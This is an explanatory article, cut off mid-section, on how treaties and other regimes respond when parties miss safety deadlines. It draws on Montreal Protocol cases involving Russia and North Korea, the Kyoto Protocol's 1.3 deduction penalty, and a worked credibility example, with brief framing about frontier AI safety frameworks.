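# What happens when safety deadlines are missed: treaties, industry rules and frontier AI commitments

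## What a missed deadline is and how a regime can respond

A safety deadline is the point by which a state or company must have done something to reduce a danger, such as ending production of a harmful chemical, destroying a stockpile of weapons or fitting brakes that stop a train automatically. Treaties, national laws, industry bodies and voluntary pledges all set such deadlines. Each of these is a regime, meaning a set of rules and the bodies that monitor and apply them. A state or company that has accepted a duty under a regime is a party to it. Parties often miss safety deadlines, and regimes respond in very different ways.

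The newest such deadlines apply to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws set some of these deadlines, and the companies' own safety frameworks set the rest. These frameworks are published policies on the risks a company tests for, the levels of risk it will not accept and the safeguards it will apply. Deadlines in environmental and disarmament treaties have a much longer history, and scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which responses to lateness work.

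### Fixed and conditional deadlines

A fixed deadline falls on a calendar date. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required industrialised countries to end nearly all consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the start of 1996.

A conditional deadline falls due when an event occurs. A company's safety framework may require certain safeguards before a model with a stated capability goes into use. In an older example, the ozone treaty gave developing countries more lenient terms and access to a special fund, but only while their consumption per head stayed below a threshold. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, recounts that in 1995 the reported figures put five developing countries above the threshold. Kuwait then said that its data contained a typographical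 error, Lebanon challenged the population statistics, and the corrected figures put both back below it. Both corrections may well have been right. But a party can nearly always dispute whether a condition has been met, which it cannot do with a calendar date, and the party usually holds the data.

### Why parties are late

A party may miss a deadline because it cannot do what it promised, or because it has judged that delay is in its interest. The date itself may have been unrealistic, in which case most parties tend to miss it, including rich and willing ones. Or the rule may change before the date arrives. In 1987 the ozone parties agreed to halve CFC consumption by 2000, and in June 1990 they replaced that target with a complete phase-out by the same year, so a country on course for the first target could be well behind on the second. Changes that weaken a rule are harder to notice. If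 a regime relaxes or postpones a duty for everyone shortly before it falls due, no party is formally late, but the protection does not arrive by the original date.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a party was unable or unwilling to meet a deadline, and an unwilling party has every reason to claim it was unable. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an article on why states keep treaties, suggests treating such explanations as a lawyer treats defences. The late party offers a reason, and the others decide whether it excuses the breach. This approach is useful for deadlines because the others usually have to judge evidence that the late party itself supplies.

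### Four responses

The regime can grant an extension, which sets a later deadline so that the party is not in breach in the meantime. The European Union does this for new members. It gave Spain and Portugal, for example, extra time to adjust to the rules of the internal market.

A regime can offer capacity assistance, which is money, equipment or expertise that enables a party to comply. It can also publicly identify the late party, which is called naming and which outside watchdogs can do too. It can impose a sanction, which is a penalty for being late, such as a fine, a trade restriction or the loss of a right. A regime may also do nothing, and onlookers draw conclusions from that too.

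A plan of action is a set of dated steps back to compliance that a late party accepts. Like an extension, it gives the party more time, but the regime still records the party as in breach. The ozone treaty's Implementation Committee had to choose between the two in 1995, when five countries, including Russia, wanted a five-year grace period. The committee treated the request as an admission of coming non-compliance and asked for plans that it could review. As Victor describes it, the committee required the party to bring its performance back up to the treaty's standard rather than tailoring the treaty to the party.

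An extension removes the original date, so the party has nothing to answer for until the new one. Under a plan, the breach stays on the record, the first missed step shows up months or years before the final date, and sanctions remain available throughout. The drawback is that a party has to accept the label of non-compliance, and some will prefer to stay away. Environmental regimes have nonetheless made that label easier to accept. *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (edited by Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009) covers adopted or draft procedures under fifteen treaties, several of which allow a late party to refer itself.

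The ozone treaty's early trouble with data gives some idea of how well the other responses work. Every party had to report its consumption of the controlled chemicals, and many did not. In 1993 the committee invited nine parties that had persistently failed to report to explain themselves. Six appeared, and five parties brought the missing data with them or sent it shortly before the meeting. Victor concludes that such exposure worked only where compliance was fairly easy, and that for developing countries the treaty's fund, which paid for data collection, mattered more. In 1994 the parties decided that a country still without baseline data could lose its funding. By the end of 1995 they had threatened one country, Mauritania, with this, and it responded almost at once.

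One case is weak evidence, and the threat could affect only countries that took the fund's money. But it shows that the four responses overlap more than the list suggests, because in this case the assistance gave countries something that a sanction could take away.

### Management or enforcement

Which response a regime should reach for depends on why parties comply in the first place, and on this there are two rival theories.

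Chayes and Chayes hold that states generally tend to keep their treaties. States help write treaties and sign what suits them, they feel bound by law, and following an existing rule takes officials less effort than recalculating costs and benefits each time. Breaches are rarely deliberate and usually result from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Chayes and Chayes therefore argue that a regime should manage late parties by clarifying the rules, paying for help, making performance visible and pressing each party to explain itself. They consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, and in a later book, quoted by Tallberg, they describe the power to impose them as "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted".

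Their best evidence on deadlines comes from the same ozone data. Only around half of the Montreal Protocol's members had filed complete figures for their yearly CFC consumption four years after governments signed the treaty. An expert group found that the great majority of the rest were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical assistance. This is good evidence that those states lacked the capacity to report, but weaker evidence for the theory as a whole, because filing a report is much easier than closing a factory and few governments had any reason to withhold the figures.

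Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that high compliance does not show that compliance is easy to achieve. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, finds similarly few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that orchestras with less rehearsal time choose easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating duties that they expect everyone to violate. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the treaty required little.

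To correct for this, they measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A small model of tariff cuts shows why depth matters. Two states each start with a tariff of 100 percent. Each gains if both cut, but gains more in the short run by cheating while the other cuts. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if the victim of cheating would retaliate for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of no more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the relation between depth and punishment depends on them much less.

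They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. American, Japanese and Italian ships all exceeded their permitted or announced tonnage, some by 20 percent or more, and neither ambiguity nor poverty explains that. In the fisheries agreements they review, the worst offenders were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets. They also point out that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before the Montreal Protocol, the other side's favourite example, was ratified.

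Chayes and Chayes had partly anticipated the charge that such treaties are undemanding. They answered that a regime may deliberately start with low requirements and raise them as experience grows. The ozone treaties, for example, went from a 1985 convention with no substantive duties to a promised 50 percent cut in 1987 and a promised phase-out in 1990. Chayes and Chayes were also more careful about compliance rates than their critics suggest. They said outright that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties, and they offered the propensity to comply as a working assumption.

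Downs and colleagues reply that where regimes did become steadily more demanding, enforcement grew too. Under the old world trade rules, a losing state could veto the ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. The much deeper agreement that created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s removed the veto and made authorisation automatic. European integration followed a similar course. Downs and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern and the management theory does not, although states that wanted deeper cooperation might have wanted stronger courts for other reasons.

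Both sides cite oil tankers, which makes them the most direct comparison of the two theories. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. It worked poorly because nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 the regime switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which keep oil and ballast water apart. The tanks were expensive, but compliance was nearly complete. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily see whether a ship had them. Downs and colleagues stress that the authorities could detain a ship without them, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right. Detention would have been useless against a breach that no one could detect, and inspection without the threat of detention would have given owners little reason to pay for the tanks.

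Downs and colleagues also make two points their opponents could accept. They concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined, although governments know little about how to bring about such changes. They also observe that political leaders often keep penalties low deliberately, because each expects to want to break the rule some day. Anyone who helps write the penalty for missing a deadline has the same motive to keep it low if they may miss the deadline themselves.

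Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argues that the two approaches work best together, and takes the European Union as the main case. A directive, the EU's usual instrument for aligning national laws, normally gives member states two years to write it into their own law. The European Commission helps with funds and guidance. If a state is late, the Commission sends it a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes it to court. Between 1978 and 2000 it sent 15,577 formal notices to twelve member states. Only 38 percent of these cases reached a reasoned opinion, and 11 percent reached the court. The court had no power to fine for most of that period, so publicity, negotiation and the prospect of losing must have settled many of the cases. After the court gained that power, the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases between 1997 and 2000, and the court had to impose only one.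 Tallberg also finds that both reluctance and weak administration caused lateness. However, the EU has an independent prosecutor and court, which most treaties and all voluntary pledges lack.

The same argument arises over the domestic regulation of companies. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing on American environmental law, concludes that deterrence works and that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, but also wants more assistance for firms. van der Heijden and Batura (2022), in *Enforcement concepts and strategies in the EU*, discuss deterrence, cooperation and mixed strategies such as responsive regulation, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and escalates if that fails.

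### How an unpunished miss changes expectations: an illustration

A deadline is credible when parties expect consequences for missing it and so plan to meet it. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a regime's deadlines can lose credibility.

Suppose that delaying a safeguard is worth $10m to a company and that the penalty for missing the deadline is $40m. Companies do not know whether the regime is firm and punishes 90 percent of misses, or soft and punishes 20 percent. At first, they consider the two equally likely. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55 percent. The expected penalty is $22m, which is more than the $10m gained by delaying, so meeting the deadline is the better choice.

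Now one company misses the date and nothing happens. A firm regime lets a miss pass 10 percent of the time and a soft one 80 percent, so the lack of punishment is eight times as likely under a soft regime. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the regime is firm falls from one in two to one in nine:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.111

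The expected penalty falls to about $11.1m, which is only just enough. A second unpunished miss takes it below the value of delay.

| What onlookers have seen | Chance the regime is firm | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses | 50% | 55% | $22.0m | Meet the deadline |
| One unpunished miss | 11.1% | 27.8% | $11.1m | Meet the deadline |
| Two unpunished misses | 1.5% | 21.1% | $8.4m | Miss it |
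| Two unpunished misses, then one punished | 6.6% | 24.6% | $9.8m | Miss it |

The last row suggests that recovery can be slow, because one punishment does not quite make up for two lapses. That result depends on the numbers assumed. If a firm regime punished 60 percent of misses and a soft one 5 percent, onlookers would learn much more from a single punishment than from a single lapse.

An extension need not have the same effect as an unpunished miss, provided onlookers can see the grounds for it and a firm regime would accept those grounds as readily as a soft one. Suppose a flood destroys a company's plant, and both kinds of regime would be equally likely to grant extra time. Onlookers then learn nothing from the extension about which kind they face, and the expected penalty stays at $22m. If instead a firm regime would grant only 30 percent of such requests and a soft regime 90 percent,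 granting one lowers onlookers' estimate of the chance that the regime is firm from 50 to 25 percent, and the expected penalty falls to $15m.

The outcome also depends on how much delay is worth, which connects the example to the argument about depth. The expected penalty is $8m even under a regime that everyone knows is soft, so if delay were worth only $5m, companies would meet the deadline however many lapses they had seen. An observer might then conclude that punishment was unnecessary. If delay were worth $25m, companies would miss the deadline from the start.

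The closest historical parallel in this literature concerns a rule about location. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably a breach, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the lack of a reaction contributed to the later Soviet decision to build a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, but this is speculation about Soviet motives. The outcome is better established. After years of American pressure, which included linking the issue to future arms agreements, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

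The example leaves out reputation. If missing the date also cost a company $3m in lost trust, the net gain from delay would be $7m, and the company would still comply after two unpunished misses. The example also assumes that every company can comply. A company that cannot will miss the deadline whatever the penalty, and a fine may take the money it needed to catch up. Finally, the example includes what delay is worth to the company but not the harm other people suffer while a safeguard is missing, so an extension that leaves credibility intact may still be a bad decision.

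### What to ask about a missed deadline

Comparing regimes as different as an ozone treaty and an AI company's safety framework requires asking the same questions about each. What was due, and was the deadline fixed or conditional? Why did the party miss it? Was the response an extension, assistance, public naming, a sanction, some mixture of these, or nothing? What did the late party do next, and what did the others do when their own deadlines arrived?

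Credibility depends on the fifth question, which is usually the hardest to answer. The regime's records tend to show what a late party did next. But other parties rarely explain why they met or missed a later deadline, and changes in prices or technology can influence them as well as an earlier lapse or punishment.

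## The Montreal Protocol: Russia in 1995 and North Korea in 2025

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used one written procedure for late countries since 1992, so their record is unusually long. In 1995 Russia, a major producer of CFCs, was about to miss its phase-out date. The other parties refused to move the date, limited Russia's exports and recommended funding to help it catch up. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's trade in one group of chemicals, the harshest measure the procedure allows. Most other cases involve small countries and small quantities, and end without a penalty.

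### How the procedure works

Every party must report by 30 September how much of each controlled chemical it produced and consumed in the previous year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes none of a chemical can still exceed its limit. The treaty's secretariat, a United Nations office in Nairobi, compares the figures with the limits and writes to any party that appears to have exceeded them. The party then has three months to explain. A case can also begin when another party complains, or when a late party reports itself.

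Unresolved cases go to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member parties. The Committee questions the secretariat and the UN agencies that work in the country concerned. It may invite the late party to appear but cannot compel it. The Committee seeks an "amicable solution" but can only recommend one. The Meeting of the Parties, the annual conference of the treaty's members, makes the decisions.

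The Meeting has a list of three kinds of measure for responding to a breach. Item A is assistance, such as money, technology, training or help with collecting data. Item B is a caution, or formal warning. Item C is the suspension of rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in controlled chemicals and access to funding. The list is only indicative, so no breach leads automatically to any of these measures, whereas the penalty in the Kyoto climate treaty is automatic.

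The measures on the list matter because of two other parts of the treaty. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990 with $240 million, pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. The treaty also bans trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A party that loses its trading rights is therefore shut out of this trade as a nonmember would be, and so is a party that leaves the treaty to escape its duties.

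Reporting has improved greatly since the early 1990s. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), 170 of 198 parties reported their data by the 30 September 2025 deadline, and 194 had done so a month later. The parties declared the other four in breach, and three of those four had sent their data by the following July.

### Russia: more time but no new date

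The Soviet Union joined the treaty in 1988 as an industrialised country, which meant early deadlines and no access to the Multilateral Fund. Russia took over those duties when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. A year later the parties brought the CFC phase-out forward from 2000 to 1 January 1996. The treaty calls this kind of change an adjustment, and it binds parties without ratification, so Russia's deadline moved closer while its economy was collapsing.

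*Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) reports that Russia first warned the other parties in October 1994, about fifteen months before the deadline. In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine jointly asked for relief, and the Committee treated their request as a self-report. Russia mattered much more than the other four because it was the region's only producer of the controlled chemicals and the main supplier of at least twenty countries.

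Until then, Russia had kept within its limits only because industrial output had slumped, as its minister acknowledged. It had not converted its factories, so it now had to restrain its industry, buy expensive imported substitutes or break the treaty. It asked for up to five more years, no new restrictions on its exports, and financial and technical help.

Russia supported these requests with the legal argument that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the treaty. This argument was weak because Russia had itself ratified the 1990 amendments. Russia also argued that the Soviet collapse was force majeure, an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from its duties. Werksman found legal opinion too divided to say whether that defence would have succeeded. Russia also pointed out that newer treaties on climate and biodiversity made allowances for former communist countries. The Committee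 never examined the first two arguments in detail, and Werksman concludes that Russia used them mainly to win sympathy.

Russia's complaint about fairness had more substance. By some calculations it had a lower income per head than Brazil. Yet Brazil could draw on the Multilateral Fund, while Russia was supposed to pay into it and owed more than $54 million by April 1996. But Russia was also lobbying to join the OECD, a group of richer economies, which made it harder to present itself as a developing country.

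The Committee replied that neither the treaty nor the parties' decisions allowed an extension for a single party, and left any such decision to the full Meeting. In December 1995 the Meeting did not grant an extension, but it noted that Russia's phase-out would be gradual and would depend on assistance, which amounted to accepting that Russia would be in breach for a time. In practice this gave Russia more time without setting a new deadline or a precedent that later parties could cite.

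The same decision limited Russia's exports. The Committee had proposed that Russia sell controlled chemicals only to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, the group of former Soviet republics. Some developing countries also wanted an explicit ban on Russian sales to developing countries, a market in which they competed with Russia. The final text allowed sales within the Commonwealth and required Russia to prevent resale to other countries, but did not explicitly forbid other sales. Russia protested that the Meeting had imposed the harshest measure without first trying milder ones.

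Russia also demanded a vote but did not get one. The secretariat ruled that when only one party objects, the decision passes by consensus and the report of the meeting notes the objection. The parties had done this only once before, over a technical matter. Werksman thinks this ruling may have mattered more than the content of the decision, because a late party could not veto the response to its delay.

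#### What the money did

Russia could not use the Multilateral Fund, so it received assistance through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in poorer countries and former communist ones. The GEF's first ozone grant to Russia was $8.6 million, and the companies that benefited were to add $5.6 million. The project replaced CFC propellants with hydrocarbons, and its designers expected it to remove 10.5 percent of Russia's 1992 CFC consumption.

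The GEF divided its Russian projects into three groups and released money for each only when Russia met certain conditions. Before approving the second group, its council asked for the Implementation Committee's opinion. The council then made the money conditional on satisfactory answers to the Committee's questions about Russia's data and plans, which let the Committee hold up a grant even though it could not compel anyone to attend a meeting.

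Some of Russia's conduct changed quickly. In February 1996, two months after Russia objected to the trade limits, its environment minister wrote that the country was restricting exports to developing countries and setting up licences to prevent resale. The Committee found Russia in breach for 1996 but acknowledged that Russia had taken important steps, and asked for further regular reports.

Russian factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, after donor governments had paid into a separate World Bank programme to close them. Russia took almost exactly the five extra years it had asked for. By refusing a formal extension, the other parties gained control over those years. Russia had to keep reporting and limit its exports, and the Committee had a say in its funding.

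How much each influence contributed is harder to judge. The economic collapse explains why Russia complied up to 1995, and it left less CFC use to replace. The treaty's expert panel thought that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by driving companies out of business, but advised against it because thousands of people would lose their jobs. The panel also expected Russia to go on making the old chemicals because it had no capacity to make the substitutes, so collapse alone would probably not have closed the factories for good.

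The trade limits were vaguely worded, and Werksman expected the GEF's money to outweigh them. Enforcement was doubtful too. The Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, reported that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount the EU allowed itself to manufacture.

Assistance is therefore the likeliest reason production ended when it did. But in 1995 the head of the panel's working group expected a delay of up to four years if Russia received no money, and Russia took five years even with money. The forecast was rough, and shutting factories permanently is a stricter standard than cutting output. Still, the funding seems to have made the closure orderly and verifiable rather than fast.

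### North Korea: the first suspension

The North Korean case concerns hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. They still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, so the treaty phases them out too, on a later schedule. The parties measure them in ODP-tonnes, which weight each tonne by its power to destroy ozone.

North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019. In October 2020 it submitted a plan of action to return to compliance by 2023, and the parties accepted it. It kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022 but not in the other years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* gives the figures, in ODP-tonnes:

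| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The 2021 breach was trivial. In March 2024 two North Korean representatives told the secretariat that the breach was a calculation error, but their government never filed the correction that would have removed it from the record. The 2023 breach was large, partly because North Korea had promised to stop production entirely that year, which the treaty did not require even in 2024. By 2024 production was about a fifth over the limit and consumption only 1.4 percent over, and both had been falling since 2020.

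North Korea's failure to respond properly to the Committee, and not just the quantities involved, led to the first suspension. Mali's 2024 consumption of another group of chemicals was more than four times its limit, but Mali answered letters from the Committee, which gave it extra time to find documents. The Committee had asked North Korea for an explanation or a revised plan in five successive recommendations, and the parties had formally cautioned it in 2020, 2023 and 2024. In mid-2025 the Committee told North Korea that it would recommend suspension unless it received a proper response. None came, and that autumn several members said that North Korea had had enough requests and warnings.

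Silence alone does not lead to suspension, though. San Marino should have reported by July 2021 that it had a licensing system for hydrofluorocarbon imports and exports. Five years later it had not done so, and the Committee was still urging it to send someone to a meeting. North Korea was also silent, but it had broken its plan and been cautioned repeatedly.

In November 2025 the parties suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea until it returned to compliance or they decided otherwise, and presented this as a way to "assist" it in returning to compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) calls this the first decision to apply item C. Werksman, however, argued that item C was the only possible legal basis for the 1995 export limits on Russia. Both accounts can be right if the report means the first explicit use. The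 1995 decision implied a ban by listing the trade that Russia could continue, whereas the 2025 decision named the measure and stated the ban.

#### North Korea's reply

North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable in a diplomatic note in December 2025 and said its plan had always depended on equipment and technology that never arrived. In July 2026 one of its diplomats told the secretariat that the country could not return to compliance because UN Security Council sanctions had blocked the technical and financial help it was due as a developing country.

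Much of this is true. When North Korea submitted its plan, it said the plan would depend on assistance from the Multilateral Fund, and the Committee's president repeated this to the parties in 2020. The UN agencies confirm that sanctions ended all their earlier ozone work in the country. The parties had therefore accepted a plan that was conditional on this assistance, and the condition was not met.

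The Security Council's sanctions were already in force when North Korea wrote its plan, and the plan did not mention them. A government that knew money might never come could have promised less, or asked to revise its promises when the money did not arrive. The Committee repeatedly invited North Korea to submit a revised plan. The UN Environment Programme could have offered information and a place in regional meetings despite the sanctions, but North Korea did not ask for either. Lack of capacity may well excuse the excess tonnes, but it does not excuse the failure to explain them for so long.

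The suspension may have little effect on supply. In 2024 North Korea reported consuming about 30 ODP-tonnes more than it produced, which under the treaty's definition of consumption means net imports of about that amount. Yet no party had reported exporting HCFCs to it since 2021. Either some exporters were not reporting their sales, in which case the ban depends on those same exporters to comply, or North Korea's figures were wrong and there may have been little trade to stop.

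Compliance has also become harder. In 2025 the HCFC limit for developing countries fell from 65 percent to 32.5 percent of their baseline, the level of past use from which the treaty measures cuts. That limits North Korea to about 25 ODP-tonnes, half of what it reported using in 2024. In 1995 the parties could offer Russia money in return for cooperation, but they cannot offer North Korea the same while the sanctions stand. The secretariat has told North Korean diplomats that it has no power to lift them.

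By the Committee's meeting in July 2026, eight months after the suspension, North Korea had not reported its 2025 data. The Committee urged it to set up a reliable channel of communication. If North Korea did not do so within 60 days, the secretariat was to look for other routes, including a third country as intermediary. The Committee also turned back to assistance, asking for a summary of what the sanctions allow and a study of whether an online workshop could help produce a new plan.

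### What usually happens

Most of the recent cases involve hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties brought them under the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. HFC limits are in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, consumed 45,975 tonnes in 2024 against a limit of 25,280. The reasons it gave included a volcanic eruption in 2021, the reconstruction that followed and a boom in hotel building. Its first plan of action ran to 2035 and delayed compliance until at least 2034 so that owners could recover what they had spent on cooling equipment. Many Committee members thought this too long, and one suggested 2029. The Meeting of the Parties rejected the plan in November 2025 and asked for another. Saint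 Vincent submitted a new plan in June 2026, promising compliance by 2027.

The refusal changed the date in the plan, but it does not explain the earlier sharp fall in consumption. Saint Vincent had restricted imports in January 2025, months before the secretariat first wrote to it, and its consumption that year was 17,599 tonnes, well within the limit. Repair businesses then struggled to get enough refrigerant, so the government raised the import quota for 2026. Under the new plan the country may use 36,002 tonnes in 2026, 42 percent over the limit, before it returns to compliance in 2027. The Committee accepted this, apparently because it preferred a realistic plan over a year of compliance followed by an unplanned relapse.

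Its draft decision for the November 2026 Meeting sets out the usual terms. While Saint Vincent keeps to its plan, the other parties should treat it as a party in good standing and continue to help it. If it fails, they will consider measures under item C. The parties have carried out such a warning at least once, in 2025.

Israel reported its own breach, having consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2024 against a limit of 1.60. It explained that the military and hospitals had needed refrigerant for older cooling systems during the war. A temporary order had lifted its import limits in November 2023. But Israel told the secretariat only on 30 September 2025, the last day for reporting its 2024 figures, which would have revealed the breach anyway. By then it was too late for other countries to influence what Israel did, whereas Russia had warned them more than a year before its deadline.

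Israel's consumption fell to 0.47 ODP-tonnes in 2025, well below its limit. In March 2026 it submitted a plan to return to compliance in 2025. That year had already ended, so the useful part of the plan is for later years, when Israel intends to replace old equipment and use recycled refrigerant in what remains. Although Israel had reported itself, the Committee proposed the same terms as for Saint Vincent, including a formal finding of breach and a caution. There was little reason for a penalty once consumption had fallen.

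Many apparent breaches turn out to be errors in the data. The 2026 report mentions sixteen possible breaches of the 2024 limits. Six disappeared when parties corrected their annual figures, and two more when the parties to the treaty approved new baselines. Zambia, for example, first reported HFC consumption two-thirds above its limit and blamed a typing error, but its next figures were still over the limit. In March 2026 it explained that it had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients, and submitted new figures that it had checked against customs records. These were within the limit, and the Committee closed the case.

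Changes to a baseline matter more. A higher baseline raises every later limit, so parties have a reason to ask for one. The Committee is strict about these requests and wants invoices, customs papers or proper surveys. Armenia asked for a baseline 56 percent higher, and at four successive meetings the Committee found its evidence insufficient. An independent check paid for by the Multilateral Fund should settle the matter in 2027. Some countries have asked for lower baselines. Belize requested a cut of 67 percent after finding a mistake in converting units.

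### Lawful ways past a date

Parties have also agreed on exemptions that let some uses continue after a phase-out date. The best-known exemptions are for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Industrialised countries had to end most uses of it by 2005. A country could ask for a critical-use exemption if it had no technically and economically feasible alternative and going without the gas would seriously disrupt a market. The Meeting of the Parties approves a quantity for a set year, and the country must account for how it used that quantity.

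These exemptions have nearly disappeared. More than ten countries had one in 2005, but only Canada had one for 2025. They differ from the extension Russia wanted because the rules provided for them from the start, a country has to justify its request before the deadline, and permission lapses unless the parties renew it. Outsiders can see why a country got more time and watch the exempted amounts run out.

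The treaty sets no phase-out date for methyl bromide used for quarantine or to treat goods before shipment, and countries did not have to justify that use. Its consumption has stayed at about 8,000 tonnes a year recently, while the use that countries had to justify regularly has almost vanished. Exporters may have fewer substitutes for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, so the comparison does not clearly show that having to justify a use reduces it.

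The parties have made a different kind of allowance for countries whose HFC baselines were low because of the pandemic. They agreed to put off judging cases like that of Saint Lucia, which exceeded its limit. The deferral lasts until 2026 data become available, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2025). This is close to an extension, though it follows a general rule and the reasons for it are visible.

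### Money for the next deadlines

Compliance with the HFC limits has been good so far. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that the Multilateral Fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries. The first target was easy, however, because it required most developing countries only to stay at or below their baseline. Even so, in December 2025 EIA counted 14 countries above their baselines, 11 of them by at least a quarter.

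Most developing countries face their first cut in 2029, and the fund may have less money for it than the treaty's expert panel thought necessary. The panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat describes this as adequate, though it is a little over half of the panel's lowest estimate.

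The panel's figures may be too high, and the large unspent balance suggests that countries have been slow to use the money they already had. But if projects do run short of money, more governments will be able to argue, as North Korea did, that they accepted a deadline on the understanding that help would come. They will not be able to blame Security Council sanctions for the missing help, as North Korea could, and the parties deciding whether to excuse them will include the donors who set the budget.

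## Climate treaties: Kyoto's penalty and the Paris submission date

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrialised countries, with an automatic penalty for exceeding them. Canada avoided that penalty by leaving the treaty. Kyoto also had a lesser sanction, suspending a country's trading rights over faulty emissions records, and countries usually responded to it within a year. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and contains no penalties. More than nine in ten parties missed its February 2025 date for submitting new targets.

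### How Kyoto's compliance system worked

Each industrialised party had an allowance of greenhouse gas emissions for the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012. As Carbon Market Watch's *Doha decisions on the Kyoto surplus explained* (2013) explains, the allowance came in tradable units, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and countries could carry unused units into the next period. A country that exceeded its allowance could still comply by buying units from others. Parties had 100 days to buy them after experts had reviewed the final year's emissions.

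The parties negotiated the compliance rules in Marrakech in 2001 and adopted them in 2005. The text, published by the UN's climate change body, UNFCCC (2005), created a Compliance Committee with two branches. The facilitative branch advised and helped parties, and could warn them if they were heading for a breach. It achieved little. In 2006 developing countries complained that more than a dozen parties had not filed a progress report due that January, and in most of these cases the branch could not get the majority it needed to act.

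The enforcement branch decided whether a party had kept within its limit, whether its emissions records met the treaty's standards and whether it qualified to trade allowances. If a party exceeded its limit, the branch deducted 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess. The party also had to submit a plan within three months explaining why it had exceeded the limit and how and by when it would comply. It could not sell allowances until the branch restored its right to do so.

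Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of environmental groups, notes that the branch could judge whether such a plan was likely to work. It also says that the Umbrella Group, a loose alliance that included Canada, Japan and Russia, fought hard in Marrakech for clear procedures to regain trading rights. The network took this as a sign that these governments expected the system to bind them fully. Ten years later, Canada left the protocol, and Japan and Russia declined to take on further targets.

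### The 1.3 deduction, worked through

Suppose a country has an allowance of 500 million tonnes and emits 510 million. The branch deducts 13 million tonnes from the country's next allowance, 10 million to make up for the excess and 3 million as a penalty. If the next allowance would also have been 500 million tonnes, it falls to 487 million. If five years pass before repayment, this works like a loan of allowances at about 5.4 percent interest a year.

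Whether the loan is attractive depends on how the price of units changes. A country that is 10 million units short can buy them at today's price, or breach and have to find 13 million later. Breach is cheaper if the price falls by more than about 23 percent in between, since 1 ÷ 1.3 is about 0.77, and any penalty in kind carries the same kind of risk.

The larger weakness is that the penalty depends on the next allowance, which the late party helps to set:

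| What the country does next | Its next allowance after the deduction | What the breach costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 500 million tonnes | 487 million | 13 million tonnes |
| Holds out for 513 million because it expects the deduction | 500 million | Nothing |
| Accepts 500 million and emits 500 million again | 487 million, exceeded by 13 million | A debt of 16.9 million tonnes in the third period |
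| Accepts no further target | None | Nothing |
| Leaves the treaty | None | Nothing |

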